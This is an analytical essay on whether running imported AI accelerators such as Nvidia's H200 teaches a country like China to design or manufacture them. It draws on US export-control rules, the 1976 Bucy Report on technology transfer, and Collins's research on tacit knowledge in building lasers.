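# Does operating imported AI hardware teach a country to build it?

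## The hardware, and who runs it without being able to build it

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models far faster than an ordinary processor can. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia; Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same kind of work. Very few companies can design an advanced accelerator, and even fewer can manufacture one, but many run them. Internet companies in China, data centers in the Gulf and research institutes in Europe all operate machines, some owned and some rented, that their own industries cannot make. The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since 2022 and began to allow some in 2026. How people judge those sales depends partly on whether they think operating the chips teaches a country to build them.

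### From the processor to the rack

Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, is a good example because much of the trade dispute concerns it. Its main parts are one processor die and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, which for an AI model is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it on a process the industry calls 4-nanometer. An HBM stack is a pile of memory chips that sits right beside the die so that data has only a short way to travel.

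The memory matters about as much as the processor. The H100, the H200's predecessor, contains the same die with five stacks of older HBM. According to Khan and colleagues, the newer memory moves data 40% faster, and Nvidia reports up to twice the performance in running large language models. Memory usually limits the speed of running a finished model (inference), whereas the processor usually limits the speed of training a new one. A company that copied the die perfectly would therefore still need comparable memory to match an H200.

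The die also has to be joined to its memory, which TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, does by setting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries much finer wiring than a circuit board can. According to *Business*, the opening part of Nvidia's annual filing of February 25, 2026, the company designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. It uses foundries such as TSMC and Samsung for the silicon wafers, buys memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and hires contract manufacturers, among them Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet, to assemble and test the final products. So even Nvidia, which designed the H200, cannot build one alone. A country that wanted to make such a chip at home would have to reproduce the skills of several companies, most of which lack the others' skills.

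One accelerator is rarely enough, so H200s commonly go into servers of eight, where the chips exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection. InfiniBand or Ethernet networks connect the servers to each other, and Nvidia sells the switches, adapters and cables for those too. With the next generation, Blackwell, Nvidia enlarged the unit from a server to a whole rack. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72*, a datasheet from an American server maker, describes one such rack, with 72 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 130 terabytes a second of traffic among the GPUs. Nvidia's engineering account of the same rack lists 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and more than 5,000 copper cables. Slides from Hot Chips (2025), an annual conference on chip design, show a metal bar rated at 1,400 amps that carries power to the trays, and a manifold that brings liquid coolant to each tray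 through connectors that engage as the tray slides into place.

Supermicro offers cooling, networking, management software and on-site installation, so a customer can own a working rack without ever having assembled one. On the other hand, people who have never bought a rack can study much of its design, because Nvidia contributed the rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, through which companies share designs for data center hardware. But Nvidia protects the chips with patents, trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements.

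The last part is the software, which is the part operators know best. Programmers use the GPU through CUDA, a development platform Nvidia introduced in 2006, and through hundreds of specialized libraries built on it. Nvidia counts over 7.5 million developers who use CUDA and its other tools, and more than half of its engineers work on software. An operator's staff may spend years with these tools and become very good at making a chip run fast without ever having seen its internal design.

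Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the company's lead in inference to designing the processors, networking, software, power delivery and cooling together "as a single system, rather than optimized in isolation". This is a supplier's account of its own product, but it implies that the reason for a choice in one part of the machine may lie in another part. Someone trying to copy the finished rack can see the choice but not the reason for it.

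### Who runs the machines, and on what terms

A customer can own AI hardware or rent time on someone else's. Cloud companies buy accelerators in bulk, and AI developers use them remotely. An owner can open the cabinet, replace a failed tray and measure the coolant's temperature, while a renter usually sees only software. The maker's help also varies. Nvidia employs engineers who help partners design and test systems and show customers how to tune their hardware and software. Both access and support differ a good deal between importing regions.

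Most European operators buy on ordinary commercial terms. The American licensing rules of October 2023 covered China and certain other groups of countries, but not most of Europe. A broader rule of January 2025 would have required licenses worldwide, but the US government announced that May that it would rescind it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that the rule was not worth replacing, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story. Europe still imports accelerators. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, for example, runs on Nvidia accelerators in racks from the French company Eviden. Yet European firms supply crucial equipment to chip factories elsewhere. In FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), a witness from the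 Foundation for Defense of Democracies told a House committee that Dutch and Japanese companies make chipmaking equipment that no one else can, including the machines that print the circuits.

In the Gulf, access to AI hardware depends on permission from Washington. Some Middle Eastern customers have needed licenses since July 2023, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates came under the licensing rules that October. On July 10, 2026, the Trump administration loosened the controls on the Emirates, making it easier to export Nvidia's chips there, along with military equipment and commercial satellites. Access in the Gulf has thus widened because of alliances with the United States, but the countries there have no accelerator maker of their own to benefit from what their operators learn.

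China does have such makers, and the terms there are much more complicated. Chinese companies have long used Nvidia's hardware. When Washington restricted the A100 and H100 in 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers reduced versions, first the A800 and H800 and later the H20, until American rules restricted those too. By the end of its 2026 fiscal year in January, Nvidia considered itself effectively shut out of the Chinese data center market.

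The opening came with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule in force since January 15. The Bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export control agency, had until then presumed that it would deny licenses for the H200 and similar chips. It now decides case by case, for chips below set limits of processing performance and memory bandwidth, provided that the exporter meets certain conditions:

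- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory has to confirm each shipment's specifications before it leaves the country.
- The recipient has to screen its own customers, so that nobody without authorization uses the chips remotely.

The Bureau kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese firm may therefore find it easier, on paper, to get a license for a data center in China than for one in Malaysia.

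Very little hardware followed at first. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received a delivery. On July 14 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports so far had been "minimal". By then Beijing was constraining the trade at least as much as Washington. *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026), in the South China Morning Post, cites analysts who thought the Chinese government wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials had told companies they could buy limited quantities for training and should prefer Chinese processors for inference.

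The first sizable deliveries, about 10,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent, arrived in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), another Reuters story. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Beijing was granting import licenses case by case and that most of the chips the United States allowed each company, up to 100,000, had to stay outside the mainland. Many of those got only as far as Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).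 Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, but Beijing had still not approved any large-volume imports.

Ten thousand H200s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and engineers can learn a great deal about keeping a cluster running from a system that size. But it is a twentieth of the 200,000 H100- and H200-generation chips that Elon Musk's company xAI had in its Colossus data center by June 2025. So far, the 2026 imports have added modestly to the hardware Chinese companies already had. Less powerful chips may come in far greater numbers, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules.

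Chinese developers also use American chips without importing them. When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on December 3, 2026, its chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers had remote access to advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Some Chinese companies may hold such chips abroad themselves. In May the Commerce Department issued guidance on a possible loophole through which their foreign subsidiaries could have obtained Blackwell chips. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga complained that the guidance let them keep the chips they had, and Kessler answered that companies without a license should report the violation themselves.

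Huang had long denied that chips were being smuggled, but at the December hearing he told Scott that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgment of smuggling. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials are investigating for diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after learning that the company did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang maintained that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them, and conceded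 that no company could stop smuggling alone.

The quantity of smuggled hardware is hard to establish, but high prices suggest that it falls well short of demand. One person familiar with the market told Reuters that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server at the end of October, about three times the price of a year earlier, and more than 20 million for a Blackwell server. The buyer of a smuggled server has physical access to it but presumably can't call on Nvidia's engineers. A developer who rents a cluster in Malaysia uses a well-supported machine remotely, while somebody else maintains it.

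### What is in dispute

Some people believe these sales help China learn to build its own chips. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told Chinese state media on January 8, 2026, that the purpose of importing technology "is to catch up better", and that catching up would lead to drawing level or even taking the lead. An FDD witness quoted the interview in testimony and interpreted it to mean that Beijing wants Nvidia's chips as a stopgap that helps Chinese chipmakers overtake Nvidia and then do without it. The witness compared selling H200s to giving China a prototype of the F-47 fighter to reverse engineer.

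Neither of them explains how the learning is supposed to happen. Wei's remark fits engineers who study the chips, but it also fits a country that keeps its AI companies supplied while its chipmakers learn by other means. The fighter comparison has a weakness too, because taking a prototype apart is different from flying a fleet. Most of the harm the witness describes, in weapons, surveillance and cyber warfare, would come from using the chips.

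Khan and colleagues come closest to the opposing view, that access gives a country the use of the machines and little else. They oppose large sales, but they count an exported H200 as an addition to China's computing power. They expect exports to do little to slow China's own chipmaking effort, and they see nothing in them that would lift the limits on Chinese manufacturing. In December 2025 they estimated that Chinese output of advanced AI chips would reach 1–2% of American production in 2026 if the United States and its allies kept up their controls on chipmaking equipment. By its own roadmap, Huawei would not match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

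A remark that FDD quotes for a different purpose supports them. Yao Shunyu, the chief scientist at Tencent, told a meeting at Tsinghua University in January 2026 that the main bottleneck was production capacity, including the equipment and software for making chips. Tencent's long experience operating accelerators had evidently not removed that bottleneck. Yao's complaint concerns manufacturing, however, so it doesn't rule out that operators learn something about design.

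The American officials and executives who favor sales make a third argument. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler justified the H200 rule by saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", and Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Both treat the foreign operator as a customer, and their argument is much weaker if operating the hardware also teaches that customer to build it.

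Building an H200 takes a designer, a foundry, several memory makers and a packaging line, and much of the disagreement comes from treating their work as one skill. If a company runs ten thousand H200s for three years and repairs them as they fail, does it learn more about designing such a machine, about manufacturing one, or only about running the next ten thousand?

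## Operating, designing and manufacturing are different kinds of know-how

What three years with ten thousand H200s can teach a company depends on which ability one has in mind: operating, designing or manufacturing.

### Three abilities and one chip

Operating know-how is the ability to install, run, maintain and program a machine that someone else made. If a training run on several thousand H200s stops, the operator's engineers have to work out whether a cable, a memory error or their own code caused the failure, remove any faulty server from the cluster, and restart from the last saved copy of the model. They also rearrange calculations so that the processors spend less time waiting for data. This work is difficult and well paid, but engineers can do it using what Nvidia publishes for programmers, without knowing how the chip's circuits work.

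Design know-how is the ability to specify and engineer a new machine, and it includes knowing why one design was chosen over another. Nvidia's engineers had to decide how much of the die to give to arithmetic and how much to on-chip memory, how fast to make the links to other chips, and how much heat the package could remove. Each choice affected the others. An owner can count the finished chip's memory stacks but can't see the alternatives the engineers rejected. Without knowing those alternatives, someone designing a different chip would struggle to tell which features are safe to change.

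Manufacturing know-how is the ability to produce a design reliably, in volume and at a tolerable cost. TSMC receives a finished layout and has to turn it into thousands of dies. When the yield (the share of dies that work) drops, its engineers have to find which of hundreds of process steps has drifted and correct it without disrupting the others. One working die per wafer may be enough for a designer testing a prototype, but it is far too few for a factory.

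Nvidia has relied on TSMC for many years without becoming a foundry, and TSMC hasn't become a rival to Nvidia despite making a great many processors. Neither has had much reason to try, so this doesn't prove that they couldn't. But even these capable firms have not automatically learned one kind of work through long, close contact with the other.

Experience operating hardware helps with one part of design, specifying what new hardware should do. Someone who has spent years fitting models onto a chip knows where it is slow and what the next one should do better. Engineering the circuits requires different knowledge.

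In 1993, Martin Bell and Keith Pavitt, economists who studied industry in poorer countries, drew a similar distinction between production capacity and technological capability. Production capacity is the equipment, operating skills, product specifications and organization of work that a firm needs to produce goods at a given level of efficiency. Technological capability is what the firm needs to generate and manage changes in any of those. A firm can buy production capacity, sometimes in a single contract. But Bell and Pavitt argued that technological capability does not build up automatically when a firm runs what it has bought, and that firms have to invest in it deliberately.

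In 1992, Sanjaya Lall proposed a more detailed scheme. He distinguished the skills a firm needs to plan and carry out an investment, to run and improve production, and to exchange knowledge with suppliers and research institutes (he called these last skills linkages). He graded each from simple routine to research-based innovation, so a firm could be advanced in one and a beginner in another.

To an AI company, a cluster of H200s is production capacity, and its products are trained models. The company may have great technological capability in models, which it constantly changes and improves, and hardly any in chips. Excellent work on imported hardware is therefore poor evidence that a company could make the hardware. Lall's linkages matter too, because the company that runs a cluster is often not the one that designs or makes chips, so what the operator learns has to be passed on to the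 chip company.

### The division in American export rules

American export controls rest on much the same distinctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "technology" as the information necessary for, among other things, the "development," "production" or "use" of an item. It defines "use" as "Operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing". "Development" is "related to all stages prior to serial production", including design research, prototypes and pilot production. "Production" means "all production stages", including product engineering, manufacture, assembly, inspection and quality assurance.

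The legal categories match the three kinds of know-how closely but not exactly. The definition of "use" leaves out programming, although that is most of what an AI company's staff do with a GPU. "Development" includes prototypes, so a country could master everything in that category and still be unable to make chips in quantity. In a note to the definitions, BIS treats a modified design as a new item, and the technology for it as development or production technology. By that standard, an operator that redesigns the cooling of its servers has started to design.

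The United States restricts these kinds of technology differently. The Commerce Control List, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations, covers technology for developing or producing advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The entry on computers also covers "use" technology for some other powerful computers, but expressly excludes it for the AI machines. The list is stricter on military electronics, where it also covers technology for operating and maintaining the equipment. The exclusion for AI machines could mean that officials consider knowing how to run them harmless, but it could just as well mean that they saw little point in licensing a machine while withholding the instructions.

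Under the eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, a company that has lawfully exported an item may generally also send "operation technology", the minimum the customer needs to install, operate, check and repair it. The company may train the customer's staff within the same limits. It may not include development or production technology, and its sales material may not be so detailed that a buyer could start production from it. According to BIS, exporters cannot send a few repair techniques on these terms, such as those for certain composite materials and quiet ship propellers, apparently because officials think those techniques would reveal too much.

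BIS also uses an example to explain which production technology counts as "required", and so needs control. In its example, the rules restrict a product only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Technologies A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400. Only D and E are "required", because they alone are "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the limit. The same test can apply to whatever a Chinese chipmaker might learn from people who run Nvidia's hardware. Anything the chipmaker has already worked out from its own products belongs with A, B and C, so learning it again changes little.

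### The Bucy Report

The idea that American policy should protect know-how more than products goes back to the 1970s, when the concern was sales to the Soviet Union. Trade had grown during détente, and much of it involved equipment with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and machinery for grinding ball bearings. Wallerstein, in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, describes growing signs that the Soviets were seeking, legally and illegally, the production "recipes" behind such goods. A task force of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's scientific advisory board, examined the problem. Its February 1976 report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, is better known as the Bucy Report, after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments.

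Bucy's four panels covered airframes, jet engines, instrumentation and solid-state devices (semiconductors). Most members were executives and engineers from American companies, including Boeing, Lockheed, General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Hewlett-Packard, and a few were officials. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the semiconductor panel. All four panels concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more to a country's strength than applied research did. They used "know-how" to mean "the detail of how to do things", which companies learned slowly and were unlikely to give away by accident, but could certainly teach.

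The detail lay in different places in different industries. The jet engine panel located it in design and development, and thought users' knowledge was already largely public. The semiconductor panel located it in manufacturing. The airframe and instrumentation panels spoke of "corporate memory" and similar things, meaning the experience of an organization as a whole. An AI accelerator depends on both difficult design at Nvidia and difficult manufacturing at TSMC and the memory makers.

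The task force wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export:

- Design and manufacturing information in bulk, together with serious teaching. This could transfer nearly all of current American practice in a fairly short time, and gave the recipient a basis for advances of its own.
- "Keystone" equipment, meaning the one special machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. The buyer gains output but learns neither the reasons behind the process nor the alternatives to it. The Dutch machines that print circuits would be an obvious example today.
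- Products that come with extensive information about operating, applying or maintaining them.

The panels also graded 17 ways that technology passes from one organization to another, listed below from most to least effective.

| Rating | Ways of transferring technology |
|---|---|
| Highly effective | Turnkey factories (supplied ready to run); licenses with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchange with ongoing contact; training in high-technology areas |
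| Effective | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licenses with know-how |
| Moderately effective | Documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
| Low effectiveness | Licenses without know-how; products sold without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

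The order also roughly reflects how much the supplier does. In an active relationship the recipient asks for something specific, applies it, runs into a new problem and asks again, usually for several years. Licenses appear three times in the table because a bare patent license gives only a legal right, while a license with teaching can transfer a great deal of know-how. The task force added that even active teaching works well only if the recipient has a clear goal with money behind it, competent people who will use the knowledge themselves, and an infrastructure that can supply parts and equipment. It thought the Soviet bloc had all three.

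All four panels gave product sales without operating data the lowest grade. They found that such sales "do not usually transfer current design and manufacturing technology", and they doubted that taking products apart helped much either. "Usually" allows for exceptions, and "current" leaves open what a customer might learn about older technology. The task force also conceded that buyers' engineers can see from a product which approach succeeded, and may then put their resources into it and abandon the others.

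It therefore advised officials to judge a finished product by its "intrinsic utility", meaning what it enables the user to do, and to pay less attention to the buyer's assurances about the intended use. The American limits on AI chips come close to applying this test, since they are based on processing performance and memory bandwidth.

### Is an AI cluster just a product?

The most relevant part of the Bucy Report here, and the least developed, is its exception for products that come with sophisticated operating information. According to the Defense Science Board, such information contains elements of design or manufacturing know-how and often accompanies complex products, such as jet engines and electronic computers. The know-how is usually dated, because it goes back to when the supplier developed the product. The table of 17 has no row for products sold with this information, so readers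 have to guess where they belong. Products sold without it rank near the bottom, while training, consulting and engineering documents, which a supplier might well add to the sale of a complicated machine, all rank far higher.

There is a good argument that a modern AI cluster falls under the exception. Customers can get help with tuning from Nvidia and with installation from Supermicro, and a liquid-cooled rack requires more than a manual. If computers of the 1970s qualified, modern clusters probably should too.

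However, the supplier's engineers mostly teach customers about the system, such as how to balance the coolant, route network traffic and keep software from wasting the processors' time. In the back-and-forth that the task force described, customers learn about whatever they ask, and operators mainly ask about operating. Very little of this concerns the circuits on the die, and I expect almost none concerns TSMC's process or memory stacking. American rules also forbid suppliers from including development or production technology in the training. So the exception plausibly applies to system design, and only weakly, if at all, to making the chip. A smuggled server that arrives without any support belongs in the table's lowest band, and rented time on somebody else's machine falls outside the table.

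The H200 is old by Nvidia's standards, but what a customer learns about it could still be useful. Its die dates from the H100, which Washington was already restricting in 2022, yet Huawei did not expect to match the H200 before the end of 2027. The task force wanted officials to ask whether an export meant a small step along the recipient's existing path or a jump beyond it, and knowledge that is familiar to Nvidia's designers could still be a jump for another company's.

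The task force came closest to discussing operators in a passage about safeguards, the conditions meant to keep exported computers out of military hands. It warned that the "mere presence of large computer installations transfers know-how in software", produces trained programmers and technicians, and gives people experience of managing large, complex systems. It said the Soviet Union could redirect all of this to strategic purposes, and no inspection could prevent it. So although the task force thought product sales transferred little technology, it believed in 1976 that running big computers taught people something important. But this was operating know-how, and the task force did not suggest that Soviet programmers would learn to build the computers.

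### What the ranking rests on, and what became of it

The ranking rests on expert judgment. The task force called it "obviously arbitrary" and warned readers against treating it as an exact measurement. It printed the grades without supporting case histories or data, and took some comfort from how closely the four panels agreed. That agreement is some evidence for the ranking, because the panels covered industries as different as jet engines and semiconductors. But the panelists all came from American industry and government, so none could speak for a firm that had received the technology. Several also worked for companies that would profit if Washington relaxed its controls on product sales. Their advice, however, would also have restricted their companies' freedom to sell know-how, which some firms were doing for large cash payments.

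Policymakers followed the experts' advice. In August 1977 Defense Secretary Harold Brown issued an interim policy on technology exports, and two years later Congress passed the Export Administration Act of 1979 to shift attention from goods to technologies. The act required the Pentagon to keep a Militarily Critical Technologies List, a provision Wallerstein considers the clearest reflection of the task force's ideas in the law. The list was classified and ran to many hundreds of pages. It emphasized manufacturing know-how and keystone equipment, but it also covered maintenance know-how and goods containing sophisticated technology.

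Applying the list was slow. Van Atta, Cauley and Gandle were still comparing ways to fit it into the review of license applications in *Integrating the Critical Technologies Approach into the Defense Export Control Process*, a 1981 contractor's study for the Pentagon. They worried about having too few people to assess each case properly within the legal time limit. The Act, as preserved in the US Code (2015), also told officials to consider how difficult it is to devise safeguards against military diversion, and the task force had been scathing on this point.

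Congress replaced most of the Act in 2018, but the present rules still reflect the task force's main distinction. They allow a supplier to teach a lawful customer how to run a machine, but require separate permission to teach anyone how to develop or produce an advanced one. In 1976 the task force hoped that officials would approve most commercial sales with little scrutiny and concentrate on know-how, whereas the US government now polices both AI chips and the know-how to make them. This is consistent with the 1976 advice only because the task force made an exception for products with significant military utility of their own.

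### A ladder of access

Access to AI hardware can mean anything from having a login to owning a factory. These forms of access can be ranked by how close they bring the customer to the people who design and make the hardware.

| Rung | What the customer works with | Know-how within reach | Nearest equivalent in the 1976 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote rental | Software, over a network | Programming and performance tuning | None |
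| Ownership | The whole machine, which staff can open and measure | Installing, cooling, replacing parts | Products sold without operating data (low) |
| Maintenance with vendor support | The machine and the vendor's engineers | Diagnosing faults; some system design | Training and consulting (high and effective), but on operating matters only |
| Joint design | Specifications, prototypes, test results | Design of whatever the partners share | Joint ventures; technical exchange (high) |
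| Licensed manufacture | Production documents, process settings, instructors | Manufacturing | Licenses with extensive teaching; turnkey factories (high) |

The biggest step is from vendor support to joint design. Until then, the customer learns about a machine that already exists, and the vendor decides how much to explain. In joint design, the customer helps make the next machine and sees which alternatives are rejected. American export rules make the same distinction. A license to export H200s can also cover operating instructions and training, but a joint design project or a production license would involve "development" or "production" technology, which the rules restrict separately.

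With Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies are mostly on the lower rungs. Developers who use data centers in Southeast Asia are renting, buyers of smuggled servers are on the ownership rung, and a company with a properly licensed cluster can reach the rung above that. Chinese companies have reached higher rungs in neighboring industries. In 2016 the American company AMD licensed a design for ordinary server processors to a joint venture in China, and three years later the US government put the venture on a trade blacklist.

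A customer may learn little from vendor support beyond what an attentive bystander can pick up. In a question published by BIS, an exporter describes engineers who repair equipment at a customer's site using experience and proprietary knowledge that go well beyond the customer's manuals. Normal business practice requires them to do the job without passing that knowledge on. Older government guidance, in *Deemed Exports FAQs*, counted information as "use" technology only if it covered all six activities in the definition, from operation to refurbishing. Many operators' knowledge of their own GPUs would fail that test, since they replace a failed module rather than overhaul it.

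The ladder is only a rough guide. A license that conveys only a legal right teaches as little as a bare product sale, even though licenses sit near the top. The ladder also leaves out scale. A company that rents ten thousand chips for a year may learn more about large systems than one that owns a single server of eight. A company can also be on several rungs at once.

### The argument in three premises

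For access alone to lead from operating a chip to building one, three things would have to be true:

1. Running the hardware reveals how its makers designed and manufactured it.
2. The operator can absorb what it reveals, or pass it on to domestic chipmakers who can.
3. This knowledge is what the importing country lacks.

If all three hold, operating teaches building. The argument is valid, I think, but each premise is open to a different kind of doubt.

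American law leaves open how much hardware reveals. According to BIS's *Release*, a foreigner can acquire controlled technology by inspecting an item, but only if the inspection reveals it. An operator's instruments show temperatures, error rates and speeds, which are effects of the design. Learning the reasons for the design takes further work, such as reverse engineering (working out from the product how someone made it). Much of what engineers know may also be tacit knowledge, which is neither written down nor visible in the product.

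Whether anyone can absorb the knowledge depends on organizations. The 1976 conditions are a sensible checklist here, although the task force meant them for active teaching. China has a funded goal and plenty of competent engineers, but it is weaker on infrastructure, especially advanced chipmaking equipment. A firm's ability to use outside knowledge also depends on what it already knows, and the firms that run the largest clusters may not be the ones best able to use lessons about circuits. They may also not want to share those lessons with a competitor. However, an engineer who leaves a cloud company for a chip designer takes the experience along.

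The premise about what the country lacks is the easiest to overlook. If Khan and colleagues and Yao Shunyu are right that production capacity is the main bottleneck, even a complete set of Nvidia's design documents would leave much of the problem unsolved. But the country could lack other things too. Chinese companies that cannot get the best chips may try to compensate by connecting more of the weaker ones, and knowledge of how to run large systems would then be more useful to them than to Nvidia's customers elsewhere.

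Running a cluster surely reveals some knowledge, Chinese engineers can surely absorb a good deal, and Chinese chipmakers surely lack some. But these premises support the conclusion only if they are all about the same knowledge. A chipmaker may badly need to know how to raise the yield of HBM production and have people who could use the answer, but using a working memory stack in a data center doesn't show how many others the factory threw away. The operator of a cluster of several thousand accelerators does see every week how faults spread through it, and a domestic company building its first large system may have had little chance to learn this. The argument could therefore succeed for one capability and fail for another in the same country, with the same imported machines.

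## Tacit knowledge and the record of nuclear weapons programs

A company that had ten thousand H200s and Nvidia's internal documents might still be unable to design a comparable chip if much of what the designers know is tacit. The term comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi. Most evidence about how much tacit knowledge matters comes from sociologists and historians who studied people trying to build something that others had already built. Their best-known cases are a laser in the early 1970s and the atomic bomb.

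### Polanyi's bulb machine

Polanyi usually drew his examples from everyday life, such as riding a bicycle. Most cyclists can't explain how they keep their balance, and some have a completely wrong idea of it, but they still ride well. He summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), published in the CIA's journal, connects the idea with Polanyi's politics. Polanyi feared that governments would try to plan science, and he argued that part of what scientists know is too personal for any state to possess.

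Polanyi also had direct experience of industry. *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) reports that he co-owned several patents and contributed to an important one for krypton lamps. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he recalled watching an imported machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary. An identical machine was working well in Germany, but the Hungarian one ran for a year without producing one flawless bulb. The factory owned the machine but lacked the know-how to operate it. If its workers had mastered the machine, they could have made light bulbs, but they would still have been far from able to build bulb machines.

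### Seven laboratories and one laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, which could run on carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. No one else had made a gas laser work above about half that pressure. The TEA laser cost £500 to £2,000, which was cheap for physics equipment, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.

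Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported on interviews at seven laboratories and at the North American laboratories that had helped them build lasers. He found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried and the literature was considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Of the twelve transfers he traced, four involved someone moving for a long period. Many visitors went home, failed, and had to call or come back. One group outside his sample built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work or explain why, and gave up.

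Secrecy explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that published articles always contained enough to show that the work had been done, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little.

But the builders also did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave the wire leads as an example. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which left a long lead between it and the top electrode. A long lead has high inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, so the laser would not work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as they had seen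 done there.

Unnecessary precision could waste just as much time and money. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very accurately, which it could not do. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminum banister rail. Collins thought that better cooperation would have saved about six months and £2,000.

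Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Every laboratory that successfully taught another had a working laser of its own, and he concluded that nobody could be a middle man without having the skill. This counts against the idea that AI companies will pass what they learn on to domestic chipmakers. A company that operates AI hardware can teach others to operate it, but it would be a middle man without the skill if it tried to teach them to build chips.

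One of the British laboratories failed to build a laser and bought one from a Canadian firm. This is the closest Collins's study comes to the case of imported accelerators, but he does not report whether owning the laser taught the staff anything about building one. Three of the seven laboratories mainly wanted the beam for other experiments, so they would have had little reason to find out.

The study was small, and Collins chose a new experimental field partly because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there. In a partial counterexample, a British defense laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser, so capable people could work out a great deal for themselves.

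### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The length of a lead is easy to write down once somebody knows that it matters, whereas balancing on a bicycle is not. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), therefore divided Polanyi's idea into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realize that anybody needs to hear it.
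- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do and its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community's life. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires some of it, because the rider has to know how local drivers behave.

Operating a machine can pass on some relational knowledge. A company that records temperatures and errors on thousands of accelerators may discover things that Nvidia knows but has not published, such as which workloads wear out a component. Operators can learn such facts only if they show up in the machine or its behavior. An owner of a TEA laser could have measured the length of its lead. Data center staff could not work out the settings of the equipment that etched an H200's die from anything they can observe, even though an engineer at TSMC could presumably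 list them in an afternoon.

Operators learn the physical skills of running the hardware, such as telling by feel when a tray has seated properly or a coolant connector has engaged. Designing a chip requires little physical skill. People who install and repair production equipment in chip factories do need it, but they learn it in the factory.

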